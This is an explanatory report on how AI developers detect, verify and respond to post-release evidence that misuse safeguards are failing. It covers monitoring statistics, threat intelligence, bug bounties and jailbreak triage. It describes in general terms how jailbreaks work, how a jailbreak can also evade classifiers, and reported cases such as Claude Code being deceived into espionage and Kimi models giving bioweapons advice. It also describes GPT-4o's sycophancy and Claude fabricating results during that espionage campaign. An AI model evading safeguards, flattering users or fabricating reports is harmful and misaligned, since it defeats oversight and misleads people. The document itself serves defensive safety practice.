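# How AI developers should respond to new evidence about the safeguards of deployed systems

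## What is a response plan for new evidence, and why do deployed safeguards need one?

Companies that build advanced AI systems release them with safeguards, which are measures that keep people from using a system harmfully and keep the system itself from acting harmfully. For example, an assistant may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. If it answers anyway, a second program may block the answer, and the company may close the account of someone who keeps asking. Developers test these safeguards before release, but new evidence about them keeps arriving while the system is in use. A response plan is a set of rules, written before release, for dealing with that evidence. It covers how staff check a report, who decides what the report means, and what the company must do after each decision.

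Suppose a developer releases a new assistant, and a week later an outside researcher emails the company a short block of text. When someone pastes it before a question about dangerous pathogens, the assistant gives an answer it should have refused to give. Nobody has come to harm, as far as anyone knows, and the researcher has told no one else. The company could block that piece of text the same day, test all its safeguards again, or take the assistant offline until it has retested them. Any of these might be right, depending on how reliably the text works, how much prohibited information it makes available, and how easily someone else could find it.

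Once staff have confirmed that the text works, a response plan allows for two main outcomes. One is an additional assessment, which is a new test of the safeguards outside the regular schedule. The other is a finding of insufficiency, which is a formal decision that the safeguards no longer meet their requirement. After such a finding, the developer must make a correction, meaning a change to the deployed system that lowers its risk, from a small patch to full withdrawal. An additional assessment can lead to a finding of insufficiency, but clear enough evidence can justify the finding without one. The conditions that require a developer to take either step are called triggers. It helps to set triggers early, because in the week after a launch the people deciding have little time to think and could lose new customers.

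### Safeguards and the ways around them

*Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards into three groups. The UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published this guidance in early 2025. The examples in the table come from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), in which Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues examine the defences of a hypothetical developer. Some of them work at the institute.

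| Group | Purpose | Examples from Clymer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System safeguards | Stop a person who has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system | Refusal training; classifiers on questions and answers |
| Access safeguards | Keep dangerous people away from the system altogether | Identity checks; account bans |
| Maintenance safeguards | Keep the other two groups effective over time | Cash rewards for reported weaknesses; daily patching |

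The full guidance document, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, covers only misuse, in which users get harmful information or actions from a system. It does not cover model theft or systems that act harmfully on their own.

Refusal training is the most familiar safeguard. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, companies train a model on examples of declined requests, or reward it for the kind of answer that people prefer. This changes how the model responds but leaves its underlying capabilities in place, including dangerous knowledge. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model to get that knowledge. The attacker may rephrase a request, split it into steps that look innocent, or hide it in another context. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues define it strictly, as a procedure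 that a computer or an unskilled person can apply to any question to get the answer that an unrestricted model would give. The researcher's text in the invented case comes close to that, at least for pathogens.

Developers often back up a model's refusals with classifiers, smaller automated systems that flag or block harmful requests and answers. A developer can instruct an ordinary language model to do this job or train a model specially for it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a specially trained classifier takes longer to set up but is usually cheaper per check, and can stop an answer while the main model is still writing it. Layering safeguards in this way is called defence in depth. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring after release, so that the failure of one does less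 damage.

Developers test how well the stack holds with red teams, people whose job is to defeat the safeguards. In the method of Clymer and colleagues, each member of the red team works through a set of harmful requests while the developer records how many they get answered and how long it takes. The resulting curve of effort against success is more useful than a verdict of "safe" or "broken", since on present evidence every system breaks eventually. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also found that the expert time needed to discover a jailbreak for biological misuse had risen fortyfold between two models released six months apart. If any jailbreak were enough to judge safeguards insufficient, no system in that report would have passed, and the fortyfold improvement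 would not have affected the result. A response plan therefore needs finer distinctions than whether a jailbreak exists.

### The five steps of a safeguard evaluation

Those distinctions depend on what the developer set out to prevent in the first place. The UK AI Security Institute recommends a process of five steps:

1. State the safeguard requirements. The developer writes down what the safeguards must prevent, by whom, and under which assumptions. A line in a usage policy that forbids cyber attacks becomes a claim that someone can test: the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyber attacks with the model.
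2. Establish a safeguards plan. The developer lists and describes the measures it intends to use, though it need not show commercially sensitive details to everyone involved.
3. Document evidence of sufficiency. The evidence may come from red teams, from tests on existing collections of harmful requests, or from attacks that other AI systems generate. Third parties should gather some of it or review what the developer has gathered.
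4. Establish a plan for regular assessment. Safeguards that were strong enough at release may weaken as new jailbreaks appear, so the developer tests them again at intervals and improves its methods as the field learns.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the assessment plan are sufficient. The developer combines the two into a justification that the safeguards meet their requirements and will go on meeting them. The institute would like outside parties to review this justification, and sees value in publishing a version of it, with redactions if need be.

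The response plan belongs to the fourth step. Regular tests catch slow decline, but new evidence can arrive between tests, as the researcher's email did, and the developer needs rules for handling it. The fifth step makes those rules part of the argument for releasing the system. The developer has to justify its claim that the safeguards will keep working, and it can hardly do that without saying how it will react when one of them fails. Clymer and colleagues present this argument as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that risk stays below a stated level.

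The first step matters just as much when the email arrives. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the requirement concerns novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A text that anyone can paste clearly falls within such a requirement, but a method that took a specialist three months to find and that only a specialist can use might fall outside it, at least until the specialist simplifies it and posts it online.

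### Why a test before release cannot settle the matter

Deployed safeguards need a response plan partly because users can spend more time testing them than experts did before release. Suppose that fifty red-teamers each spend a hundred hours attacking a system, for a total of 5,000 hours, and that a million users each try for one minute after release, for a total of more than 16,000. A minute of casual use is worth less than a minute of expert work, but users also try stranger things. Faults can also take years to find. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. People were still finding new faults in it years after its release, including one user who discovered that the meaningless string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

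Users also spread jailbreaks. Most people who look for them don't want to hurt anyone, as Clymer and colleagues point out, but they share what they find, and a novice with bad intentions can pick it up. A red team measures how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak, and sharing reduces that effort. Even if the first jailbreak takes an expert two hundred hours to find, the next user can copy and paste it. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues would have the red team keep working after release, search the internet for other people's methods and even buy jailbreaks on the dark web, as a real attacker might.

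Meanwhile, the developer keeps changing the product. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the example of a company that begins to offer fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further on their own data. The earlier test results may then barely apply to the changed product. The Frontier Model Forum reports that harmful fine-tuning can quickly undo a model's safety training, sometimes with only a few dozen examples.

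Even if the developer changes nothing, other people build things around the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, observes that a system may perform differently once someone connects it to a web browser or a calculator. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* reports the AI Security Institute's finding that better access to tools, through improved software around the model, consistently raised scores on its cyber evaluations, which test hacking ability. The safeguards may be exactly as strong as on the day of release, but a user who gets past them can do more damage, so a requirement written for the weaker combination of model and tools may no longer be strict enough.

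Some changes after release reduce risk. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a model may become less risky as society gets better at defending itself. Developers also patch vulnerabilities, although the Frontier Model Forum warns that patching can make a model so cautious that it refuses ordinary medical questions. A pre-release test still gives the developer a baseline for later tests, but its results go out of date at a rate nobody can predict.

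### From repeated risk assessments to response plans

The idea that developers should reassess models after deployment predates the institute's guidance. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, a group from universities, think tanks and AI companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed it in 2023 as one of several safety standards. They wrote that if new information shows a model is riskier than the developer first thought, the developer should reassess the deployment and tighten restrictions where necessary. They suggested repeating a light version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update. They also recommended that developers open channels through which people can report incidents. If a repeated assessment moves the model into a different risk category, the developer should promptly change its safeguards to match, and it should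 have the legal and technical means to withdraw the model at short notice. The developer therefore cannot publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) until it seems safe to do so, because it cannot recall copies that other people have made.

The white paper's proposal already contains most of a response plan, in which evidence leads to an assessment and the assessment leads to a change in the system. The idea seems to have been uncontroversial. Anderljung and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts in which 97% agreed that leading AI companies should keep evaluating their models for dangerous capabilities after deployment. However, the proposal said little about how much evidence should start the process, and it left "large updates" for others to define. It was also concerned mainly with what models can do, and less with how strong their safeguards are.

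Others filled in parts of this over the next two years. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, also from 2023, called on companies to specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to measures at each threshold, and be ready to pause development or deployment if those measures were not in place. Leading AI companies had made voluntary commitments in July of that year, but *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that these left significant room for further work on monitoring and incident response after release. In 2024, IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* asked that the US government's draft guidance treat collecting information about misuse and responding to it as two separate objectives. The distinction matters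 because a company can collect this information diligently without knowing how to respond to it. NIST, the US standards agency, published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in January 2025. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) welcomed its recommendations to plan for risks in advance, test thoroughly before release and monitor for harms afterwards.

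At about the same time, the UK institute's *Principles* shifted the focus to the safeguards, which the developer assesses and reassesses against a written requirement.

### How a response plan differs from incident response

Many companies already have an incident response procedure, which starts when harm has occurred or an attack is in progress. If criminals break into a network, for example, a computer security team works to contain and repair the damage. AI developers need such a procedure too, but in the invented case there is only an email and no incident, so a team that waits until someone is harmed would not act.

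A response plan can start earlier, from evidence that harm has become easier. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that continuously estimates how much risk its assistant adds and acts when the estimate is on course to cross the limit. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all safeguards. Risk does not jump at once, because a novice attempting large-scale harm may need months of work even with the assistant's full help. It takes three months to cross the limit, which leaves time for a developer that has promised to correct the problem within one month.

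The three-month figure comes from what Clymer and colleagues call a toy model, and its parameters are highly uncertain, so the figure should not be applied to real systems. They also concede that the approach probably fails where a user could do great harm within days, and they leave that problem open. A developer that responds to predicted harm will also sometimes restrict a useful product over a danger that would never have materialised, and Clymer and colleagues worry about evaluations so conservative that they raise false alarms.

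When someone misuses a system, both procedures apply. The incident team handles the attack and its victims. Under the response plan, the developer works out whether the safeguards that let the attacker through still meet their requirement for everyone else who might try. Sometimes they will, as when a well-funded group of specialists does real damage with an assistant whose safeguards were only required to stop novices. The developer then has an incident but no finding of insufficiency, though it might reasonably question whether the requirement was right.

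## What evidence arrives after release, and how far can each kind be trusted?

Evidence that a developer's safeguards may be failing comes from researchers' reports, the company's own monitoring, threat intelligence and users. These sources differ in how fast they work, how much they cover and what errors they tend to produce. A developer that knows a source's usual errors can judge how much checking a new report needs before anyone acts on it.

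Developers can also check one stream of evidence against another. In the invented case, the developer can search its stored conversations for the researcher's block of text to see whether anyone else has used it. If a dozen accounts pasted in the same text last week, the problem is more urgent than it seemed from the email alone.

### Internal monitoring

Monitoring is usually the fastest source of evidence, because it works on conversations as they happen. It starts with classifiers, which score each question or answer for how likely it is to be harmful. The developer sets a threshold above which the system blocks the answer or queues the conversation for review. A lower threshold catches more harm but produces more false alarms. Staff can also read a random sample of conversations, flagged or not, which may turn up problems that nobody built a classifier for. In account-level review, they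 look at everything done over days or weeks by one account, or by a group of accounts that seem to belong together, and search for patterns that don't appear in any single conversation.

Flags are hard to interpret when misuse is rare. Suppose an assistant handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. On an average day it produces:

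- real flags: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- false alarms: 0.001 × 9,999,990 ≈ 10,000

Only 9 or 10 of about 10,000 flags are correct, or roughly one in a thousand. The classifier's error rate is low, but harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones a million to one, so false flags far outnumber correct ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

If a reviewer needs two minutes for each flag, the day's queue takes 333 hours, a full day's work for more than forty people. A second, slower check can shorten the queue. If it keeps 95% of the real cases and only 1% of the false alarms, the reviewers receive about 109 conversations a day, 9 of them real cases. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both flag toxicology students as poisoners, the second will remove few of the first's false alarms.

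The base-rate problem also makes the number of flags a poor measure of whether misuse is growing. If harmful conversations doubled from 10 to 20 a day, the expected number of flags would rise from about 10,010 to 10,019, an increase too small to notice because chance alone moves the daily count by about 100 in either direction. On the other hand, a sudden jump of 2,000 flags may only mean that people are curious about a virus in the news. A developer that wants a trigger based on monitoring should therefore count confirmed cases of misuse, even though these take longer to collect.

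#### What a clean sample proves

Random sampling avoids the classifier's mistakes, but measuring rare harm this way takes very large samples. Suppose staff read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small, a result called the rule of three. Staff can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

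An upper limit of 0.1% still allows for 10,000 harmful conversations a day out of 10 million, a thousand times the 10 a day in the example. At the example's true rate of one in a million, a sample of 3,000 has about a 0.3% chance of containing a harmful conversation. To lower the limit to one in a million, staff would have to read three million conversations and find no harmful ones, without overlooking any.

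Sampling works much better for common faults. A fault that affects one conversation in a hundred will turn up about thirty times in a sample of 3,000. Staff can also sample conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold, where missed harm is more likely, but the result then applies only to those conversations.

The rule of three also assumes that failures occur at random, so it doesn't apply to attackers. If a red team fails 3,000 times to break a safeguard, the next attacker's chance of success is not necessarily below 0.1%. Attackers search for weak spots, and once one of them finds one, the same attack may work every time.

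#### Accounts, and the attacks that monitoring misses

Account-level review helps because random false alarms rarely hit the same person repeatedly. If an ordinary user has 20 conversations a month, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more false flags that month is about one in a million. Someone who makes 20 harmful requests would receive about 19 flags. In practice, false alarms are less random than this. A virologist or a professional security tester asks about alarming subjects every day and may set off the classifier repeatedly, so a reviewer still has to work out what the person is doing. A careful attacker can also spread harmful requests over many accounts.

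A worse weakness of monitoring is that it undercounts attacks that fool the monitor itself. For example, a service might receive 100 harmful requests a day, of which its classifier flags 95 and misses 5. If a jailbreak that also fools the classifier then spreads online and 60 of the 100 requests use it, the classifier flags 38 and misses 62. The company would see recorded misuse fall by more than half, even though about twelve times as many harmful requests were getting through.

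The 95% in these examples has the same problem, because a developer can only measure a classifier's success on attacks it already knows about. The developer can partly remedy this by sending its own test attacks through the live system, or by keeping old conversations and running each improved classifier over them, within the limits of its privacy promises. It can also watch for signs that don't depend on a conversation's content, such as how fast an account sends requests. None of these methods gives a reliable count of the attacks that nobody has thought of.

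### Threat intelligence

Threat intelligence teams try to find out what malicious actors are doing. They follow suspicious accounts on the service, read the forums and markets where people trade jailbreaks, and exchange information with other companies and governments. They can learn whether dangerous people are using the system and what they get from it, which no red team can.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one such investigation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company says it detected an espionage operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a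 handful of successful break-ins. It estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself, while people picked the targets and approved the most important steps.

Reviewing requests one at a time would have been a poor way to catch this group, because its operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work and their software issued tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, at several per second.

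During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It banned accounts as it identified them, which limited the damage before it knew the full extent of the operation. It also improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Anthropic disclosed the case publicly on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity.

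The ten-day figure is useful for writing a response plan, but it is measured from detection. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign and acknowledges that the deception worked long enough to launch it, so outsiders can't tell how long the safeguards had been failing before anyone noticed.

The case is strong evidence that a capable group got past Claude's safeguards and used the model in real attacks. It is weaker evidence about how much the model added to the group's abilities. The model did a large share of the work, but a well-funded group that relied mostly on standard hacking tools, as this one did, might have broken into the same organisations with more staff instead.

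Some of the attackers' own evidence was also wrong. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. An investigator who trusted Claude's summaries would count break-ins that never happened. Anthropic says it validated the successful break-ins, but its published account includes none of the internet addresses or files that outsiders would need to check this or the attribution to China. Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude. It thinks attackers probably use other companies' models in similar ways, which is plausible, but its own records can't establish this.

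More recent reports have the same limits on a larger scale. A catalogue entry for Anthropic's September 2026 report lists 37 GTG labels. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes the report as a long list of misuse over the previous eight months. Some of the examples resembled earlier disclosures, but the possible weapons work was more unusual, because past examples of biological misuse had generally come from research settings. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings "chilling examples". They show that the danger is more than theoretical, but readers can't calculate a rate of misuse from the 37 labels, which cover only what one company found and chose to publish. The groups it caught may also be less careful than the ones it missed.

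### User reports

Users report problems through feedback buttons, support requests and complaints on social media. On a large service, they can notice a visible fault within hours. An instructive example came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. This fault affected ordinary users and did not involve an attacker defeating a safeguard.

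OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began to release the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release and began to monitor early use |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended; late that night, changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) |
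| Monday 28 | Began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had supported even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI cites both user feedback and internal signals. The company made a first correction about two days after full release, and it had an earlier version ready to restore.

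OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model through fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. But none of the tests that decided whether an update could go out measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

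The A/B test failed because OpenAI judged the finished model partly by whether users liked it, and a test that relies on approval is unlikely to reveal that a model has become too eager for approval. Among other changes, OpenAI had started to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as one of the signals in training. It believes this weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, since users can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's testers had worked from their own impressions of the model, which explains why they could notice a problem that the ratings didn't show.

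User feedback includes ratings, which show what people enjoy, and complaints, which show what bothers them enough to write about. Either can be a poor guide to safety. Complaints also rise when a problem becomes famous, so a tenfold increase may reflect one viral post. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts OpenAI's audience at 500 million people a week. Even if only one user in 100,000 complained, the company would receive 5,000 messages.

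The quick withdrawal of GPT-4o is no reason to expect failures of misuse safeguards to be noticed as quickly. Millions of people could see the flattery in their own conversations, and many disliked it. Someone who persuades an assistant to help with a weapon has got what they wanted and won't report it. Most users never make such requests, so they can't report the failure either. At best, an honest user finds a jailbreak on a forum and reports it to the developer. A lack of complaints is therefore almost no evidence about whether safeguards against serious misuse are working.

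Developers can do a little to get better reports from users. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that it had put too little detail in its release notes. Users who noticed something odd had no easy way to connect it with a new version. The company promised to explain even small updates and said it might invite volunteers to try some of them early.

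### External research

Outside researchers look for weaknesses on purpose and usually write down how they found them. They may be academics, security firms, government testers or employees of another company, as when Amazon reported on the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A good report from them is often the best single piece of evidence a developer gets, because the developer's staff can repeat the test. Severity scores can then help staff decide which reports to deal with first.

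#### Bug bounties and disclosure channels

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Software companies have long used them, usually together with coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company first and gives it time to fix the weakness before publishing. This gives the company a head start over attackers and also puts some pressure on it, because the finder will normally publish in the end.

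This system suits AI safeguards less well than ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a software bug with one change and confirm that the attack no longer works. After a developer blocks one jailbreak, slightly different versions may still succeed, so it is harder to tell whether the problem is fixed or whether the next report describes a new one. The evidence itself may also be dangerous, because a researcher who wants to prove that a model gives real help with a pathogen has to obtain some of that help and send it to someone.

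The company must also choose whom to invite. Letting anyone take part brings in more people and more unusual ideas, but it also brings many weak reports and encourages strangers to try to extract dangerous information. Admitting only vetted researchers lets the company share more with them and check their results more closely, but it excludes useful outsiders the company didn't think to invite. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has asked researchers how to adapt disclosure to AI safeguards. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) responds by comparing open and restricted programmes and considering what motivates people to take part. Parsons writes for Intigriti, a company that provides crowdsourced security testing, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

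Many AI companies offer no channel for reporting flaws in their systems. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao et al., 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure policy and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI. Vendors commonly accepted reports about unauthorised access to data or model theft, but jailbreaks were among the things they most often excluded. A researcher who finds a way past a model's safeguards may therefore be unable to report it through the company's official security channel. The paper also concluded that disclosure policies had lagged behind both AI incidents and academic publications.

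Companies may have sensible reasons to exclude jailbreaks from a bounty programme. A programme that pays for every jailbreak could get thousands of trivial ones, and the company may prefer to collect jailbreaks through a separate form. But a company that excludes jailbreaks and offers no other way to report them will miss some of the most useful evidence about its safeguards.

#### Legal protection for researchers

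Researchers who test safeguards also take a personal risk, because showing that a safeguard fails usually means breaking the terms of service. The company can close their accounts, and in some countries it might accuse them of breaking a contract or a computer misuse law. Monitoring increases this risk, since a classifier may not distinguish an honest test from a real attack.

The usual answer is a safe harbour, which is a promise by the company not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith and follow published rules. The rules might require testers to report what they find promptly, stay away from other users' data and keep hazardous details private. The promise binds only the company, so a public prosecutor or another firm whose systems the test touched could still take action. The meaning of "good faith" is also open to dispute, particularly if the company decides it after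 the test.

If only people with a contract or a good lawyer feel safe testing a model, the developer will hear mostly from them. It will hear little about faults that others would have found, for instance in less common languages, and may mistake the lack of reports for evidence that its safeguards are strong.

#### Mindgard and Moonshot AI

Even a researcher who follows the usual procedure may get no answer. Mindgard, a British firm that tests the security of AI systems, first reports a problem to the organisation best placed to fix it and gives it a chance to do so. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* balances this against the public's interest in timely information. Mindgard's *Disclosures* counts 156 vulnerabilities that the firm has reported to 24 vendors since mid-2025. The vendors accepted 132 as valid and confirmed fixes for 98. These figures come from a company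 that sells security testing, and they include ordinary software faults as well as any problems with safeguards.

In July 2026, the firm Mindgard got two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to give advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. The news site bdnews24 reports in *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026) that Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later. Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked the developer for comment in September. Mindgard published its findings on 12 September, 47 days after its first email.

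Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed third-party scrutiny and was in discussion with Mindgard, and it began an internal review. It told Mindgard by email that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal testing. According to ynet's *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת*, an Israeli news report, Moonshot didn't reject the findings but criticised the decision to publish them. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, replied that Moonshot had known since July and that Mindgard had withheld key details of the method.

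Moonshot's reply about refusals doesn't contradict Mindgard's finding, because a model can refuse 99% of dangerous requests in a standard test and still answer nearly all of them after a jailbreak. To rebut the finding, Moonshot would have had to repeat Mindgard's attack and show that it failed. A high refusal rate mainly shows that the model turns away people who ask directly, so developers should be careful not to cite it in response to a reported jailbreak.

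Mindgard's researchers showed that the safeguards on Kimi models failed to stop them from answering. But the researchers did not establish whether the models' advice would work, as Ghosh notes in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*, so their evidence doesn't show how much the answers would help someone who wanted to cause harm. Finding that out often requires experts in biology and laboratory work, whom a security firm may not employ.

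Government testers from the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, and NIST published their assessment. During the tests, the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop cyber exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. This supports the general impression that the model's safeguards were weak, but it doesn't confirm Mindgard's report about biological weapons, because Mindgard and the government testers tested for different things.

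Moonshot had fewer options than most developers in this position because Kimi is an open-weight model, and Moonshot can neither monitor nor patch the copies that people run on their own machines. A quick reply in July could still have helped the company protect its own service and improve its next model. It would also have taken little effort, since it requires only an address that somebody reads and a deadline for the first answer.

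Companies other than Moonshot, including some outside China, also reply slowly. In *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Mindgard complains that Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, took more than six months to respond publicly to a report of a serious software flaw, and did so only after Mindgard had published the details. Cursor described the matter as a responsibility it shares with its users. The flaw was in the software, not the model's safeguards, but the incentive is similar. If a company reacts only to publicity, researchers will learn to publish sooner, and the developer will lose the chance to fix problems before others learn of them.

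### Weighing the streams together

Evidence from two streams is stronger than evidence from one if the streams are independent. The news reports about Moonshot all go back to the BBC and Mindgard, so a developer that counted them separately would count one finding several times. The evidence would be stronger if a researcher reported a jailbreak, the developer found the same text in the conversations of several suspicious accounts, and a threat intelligence team then saw someone selling it, because although each observation could be wrong, they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way.

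A lack of reported problems also means more from some sources than from others. Months of failed attacks by a skilled red team are decent evidence that a system's safeguards are strong, but a lack of user complaints about help with biological weapons is no evidence of that. The speeds in the table are rough estimates and vary a good deal from case to case.

| Stream | Speed | Coverage | Typical error |
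|---|---|---|---|
| Internal monitoring | Seconds to days | All traffic that the developer can see, but only for patterns that its tools or staff recognise | Thousands of false alarms, and no flag when an attack also defeats the monitor |
| Threat intelligence | Days to months | Groups that investigators have managed to find | Taking the known cases for the whole, or a large share of the work for a large uplift |
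| User reports | Hours to days for visible faults; often never for misuse | Faults that ordinary users notice and dislike | Approval of harmful behaviour, and waves of complaints that follow publicity |
| External research | Weeks to months, including the wait for a reply | Weaknesses that researchers choose to look for and feel safe to test | A real jailbreak whose practical danger nobody has measured |

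## How is a report checked and its severity rated?

Before a developer can decide how to respond to a report like the researcher's email about pathogens, its staff have to establish what the report shows. A sensible response plan has six steps: log the report, reproduce the result on the live system, look for duplicates, compare the output with what people can get elsewhere, test how far the method generalises, and give the case a severity rating and an owner. The easier steps come early so that a biologist doesn't spend a week assessing a method that never worked.

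### From an email to a confirmed jailbreak

A useful log entry contains the exact text the researcher sent, the answers they received, the time the report arrived and the model version. The version matters because some products switch models automatically. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Users get a notice, but a researcher who overlooks it could report an answer from the weaker model as a failure of the stronger one.

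Staff should then try the text on the live system, through an ordinary account and with every classifier running, because a bare copy of the model may answer a question that the product would block. One attempt isn't enough, because a prompt that fails once may work when repeated, as Kumari reports in *Explained*, citing Microsoft. If the text works on one try in five, five attempts will all fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), while twenty will all fail only about 1% of the time. Staff should therefore record the success rate rather than only whether the text worked.

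They also have to decide what counts as success, which *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls a fundamental and unresolved problem. Chu and colleagues found that existing methods rely on poor proxies or on one overall impression of the answer, and often misread what the model wrote. For example, a program that only looks for refusals would misjudge an answer that begins "Certainly, here are the steps" and continues with nonsense, or one that begins with a refusal and then gives the steps anyway. They propose scoring an answer in parts, but for a question about pathogens the developer will still need someone who knows whether the parts are correct.

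Duplicates are also hard to recognise, because two texts that look nothing alike may exploit the same weakness. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from a nonprofit that researches AI security, counts 448 distinct universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5. FAR.AI built its attacks by combining techniques from a list of just over 60, so a developer that received 448 separate reports might have far fewer weaknesses to repair. Staff can test for a duplicate by checking whether a fix for one report also stops the other. They should link duplicates rather than delete them, since a second person finding the same jailbreak independently is evidence that a third could. Another company may also have received a report of the same weakness. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, and the Forum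 gives jailbreaks as an example.

### What the jailbreak adds, and how far it reaches

Once the staff have confirmed the jailbreak, they need to know whether it gives an attacker anything that weaker models, search engines and public tools do not. Anthropic made this comparison in June 2026, after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and says all eight produced the same demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no capability unique to its strongest models.

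A comparison like this is only fair if the other models get the same instructions and the same number of tries. Telling a weaker model where to look for the flaw, for instance, makes the task much easier. A weaker model may also match a stronger one on the examples in a report but fall behind on harder ones, so staff should also test the models on tasks that the researcher didn't try.

To find out how far the method generalises, the staff apply it to a larger set of harmful requests and count how many succeed. They need more than a few requests, because a method that works on half of all requests will succeed on four out of four about once in every 16 trials. They also need a definition of a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. A jailbreak that worked on 80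 of 100 pathogen questions would meet this definition but not the stricter one from Clymer and colleagues, which requires it to work on any question. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic and its partners want to agree on a standard definition.

The last step is to rate the severity and name one person as the case's owner. The owner follows the case until the developer closes it, including the stage a month after a patch when somebody has to confirm that it still works.

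### The safety margin and three kinds of jailbreak

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by the kind of behaviour they unlock. The sorting depends on the safety margin, Anthropic's term for requests that are probably harmless but close to the line between harmless and harmful. Its classifiers block these requests on purpose, because any classifier makes mistakes near that line. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

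A fuller document that Anthropic published in July 2026 shows where the margin lies. It divides cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which professional security testers also do.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models or tools can already find.
- Benign uses, such as debugging.

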